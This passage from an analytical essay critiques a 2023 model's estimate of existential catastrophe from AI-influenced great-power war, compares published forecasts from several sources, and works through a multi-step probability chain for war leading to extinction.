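The right-hand column depends heavily on the model's assumption that, in each of the sixteen futures, a catastrophe without loss of control has at least a 20% chance of being irrecoverable. This minimum alone guarantees a result of at least 20% × 16.9%, or 3.4%. If the average chance were 5% rather than 35%, the result would be 0.8%, and at 1% it would be 0.17%.

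The essay defends the floor by arguing that nuclear war and engineered pandemics would be devastating, and that losing 95% of humanity could end civilisation for good because survivors would lack easily mined fossil fuels. But the starting forecasts count any catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and the population recovered within about two centuries. A one in five chance of permanent ruin seems far too high for catastrophes that kill close to a tenth of humanity.

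The starting number may also be wrong for this purpose. Forecasters who read "artificial intelligence failure-mode" probably thought of AI systems going wrong. They might have put a nuclear war between states in the nuclear war category, even if AI had helped cause it. Yet the model attributes 65% of the AI catastrophes they forecast to AI that people still control.

The 6.0% is not an estimate of extinction through war either, because it covers existential catastrophes, including a permanent dystopia. "Everything else" includes lasting totalitarian rule and futures that merely fall short of humanity's potential. The figure also excludes wars that automated military systems escalate by accident, which the model counts as loss of control.

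The essay notes that its total of 11.7% is close to the 12% that Metaculus forecasts imply for a catastrophe killing at least 95% of people. This agreement means little because both figures rest on the same 38% and 46%, and only the essay's total is conditional on AGI having arrived. Dividing the 12% by 65% to make the two comparable would raise it to about 18%. The essay acknowledges that it uses single numbers instead of ranges, and it advises others to test its claims independently.

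### Which figures can be compared

The keeper of a database of existential-risk estimates warned in a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results* that most of them aren't directly comparable, because people define the outcomes differently. The figures closest to the subject of war illustrate the problem:

| Estimate | Outcome | Period or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five forecasters, 2022 | Extinction through war | By 2100 | 0.1% |
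| Clare, 2022 | Extinction through war | By 2100 | 1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction through nuclear war | By 2100 | 0.074% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe that great-power war helps to cause | 100 years | 1.7% |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 (implied) | Existential catastrophe through AI-driven war | No fixed date | About 1% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Most people die, without AI takeover | Ten years from powerful AI | 9% |
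| 2023 model | Existential catastrophe without loss of control | If AGI arrives by 2070 | 6.0% |

Clare and the five forecasters answered the same question, so the tenfold gap between their estimates is a real disagreement. The forecasters doubted that the power law holds for the deadliest wars and thought that killing everyone through war would be very hard. Both groups in the tournament thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, but a war in which AI made nuclear weapons deadlier could belong in either category.

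Christiano's 9% and the model's 6.0% can't be compared with any of the extinction figures. They also don't corroborate each other, because one measures deaths and the other measures lost potential. Ord's 1.7% is closer to a later guess by Clare, who put the chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war by 2100 at 1% to 2%. But Clare knew Ord's work, so the two estimates aren't independent.

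### Working through the chain

The four-step chain from the start makes it easier to see where people disagree. Suppose that AI is certain to change how the great powers compete or fight, so that P(A) is 1, and that the other probabilities cover the rest of this century. Two sets of illustrative inputs give very different results:

| Step | Lower inputs | Higher inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
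| Great powers go to war | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| They use weapons of mass destruction on populations | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| Nobody survives | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| All of these | 0.02% | 1.2% | 60 |

The last step accounts for more of the gap than the other two combined. Changing it alone from 1% to 10% would raise the lower result to 0.2%.

Evidence for the first two steps is thin but consistent with these inputs. Clare and the five forecasters put the chance of a great-power war between 23.5% and 45%. Multiplying the probabilities of the first two steps gives 2% with the lower inputs and 12% with the higher ones. The tournament's forecasts of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, 4% and 8%, fall within that range.

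Dividing each tournament group's probability of extinction through nuclear war by its probability of a nuclear catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the chance that such a catastrophe would cause extinction. The result is about 2% for superforecasters and 7% for specialists. A small group of Metaculus forecasters gave a 2% chance of extinction if at least 1,000 nuclear weapons exploded. These estimates look high compared with RAND's finding that there was no plausible way for nuclear weapons to kill everyone. People find it hard to distinguish 1% from 0.01% when they have no experience of either, and may settle on a small round number. The chance that a war fought with present weapons would cause extinction could be well below 1%.

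An estimate near 10% would depend on a weapon that can reach isolated survivors, such as a mirror bacterium or a self-copying machine. The most useful evidence would therefore come from biology and chemistry. If researchers showed that mirror bacteria would starve outside the laboratory, the estimate should fall substantially, regardless of relations between the United States and China.

Neither result in the table measures how much AI adds to the risk. Suppose that without advanced AI, the chances for the three steps would have been 30%, 20% and 1%. The risk of extinction through war would then have been 0.06%. The higher inputs in the table give 1.2%, so AI would be responsible for the other 1.14 percentage points. Of the survey teams described here, only Clarke and colleagues tried to isolate that difference, which they did through their definition of war.
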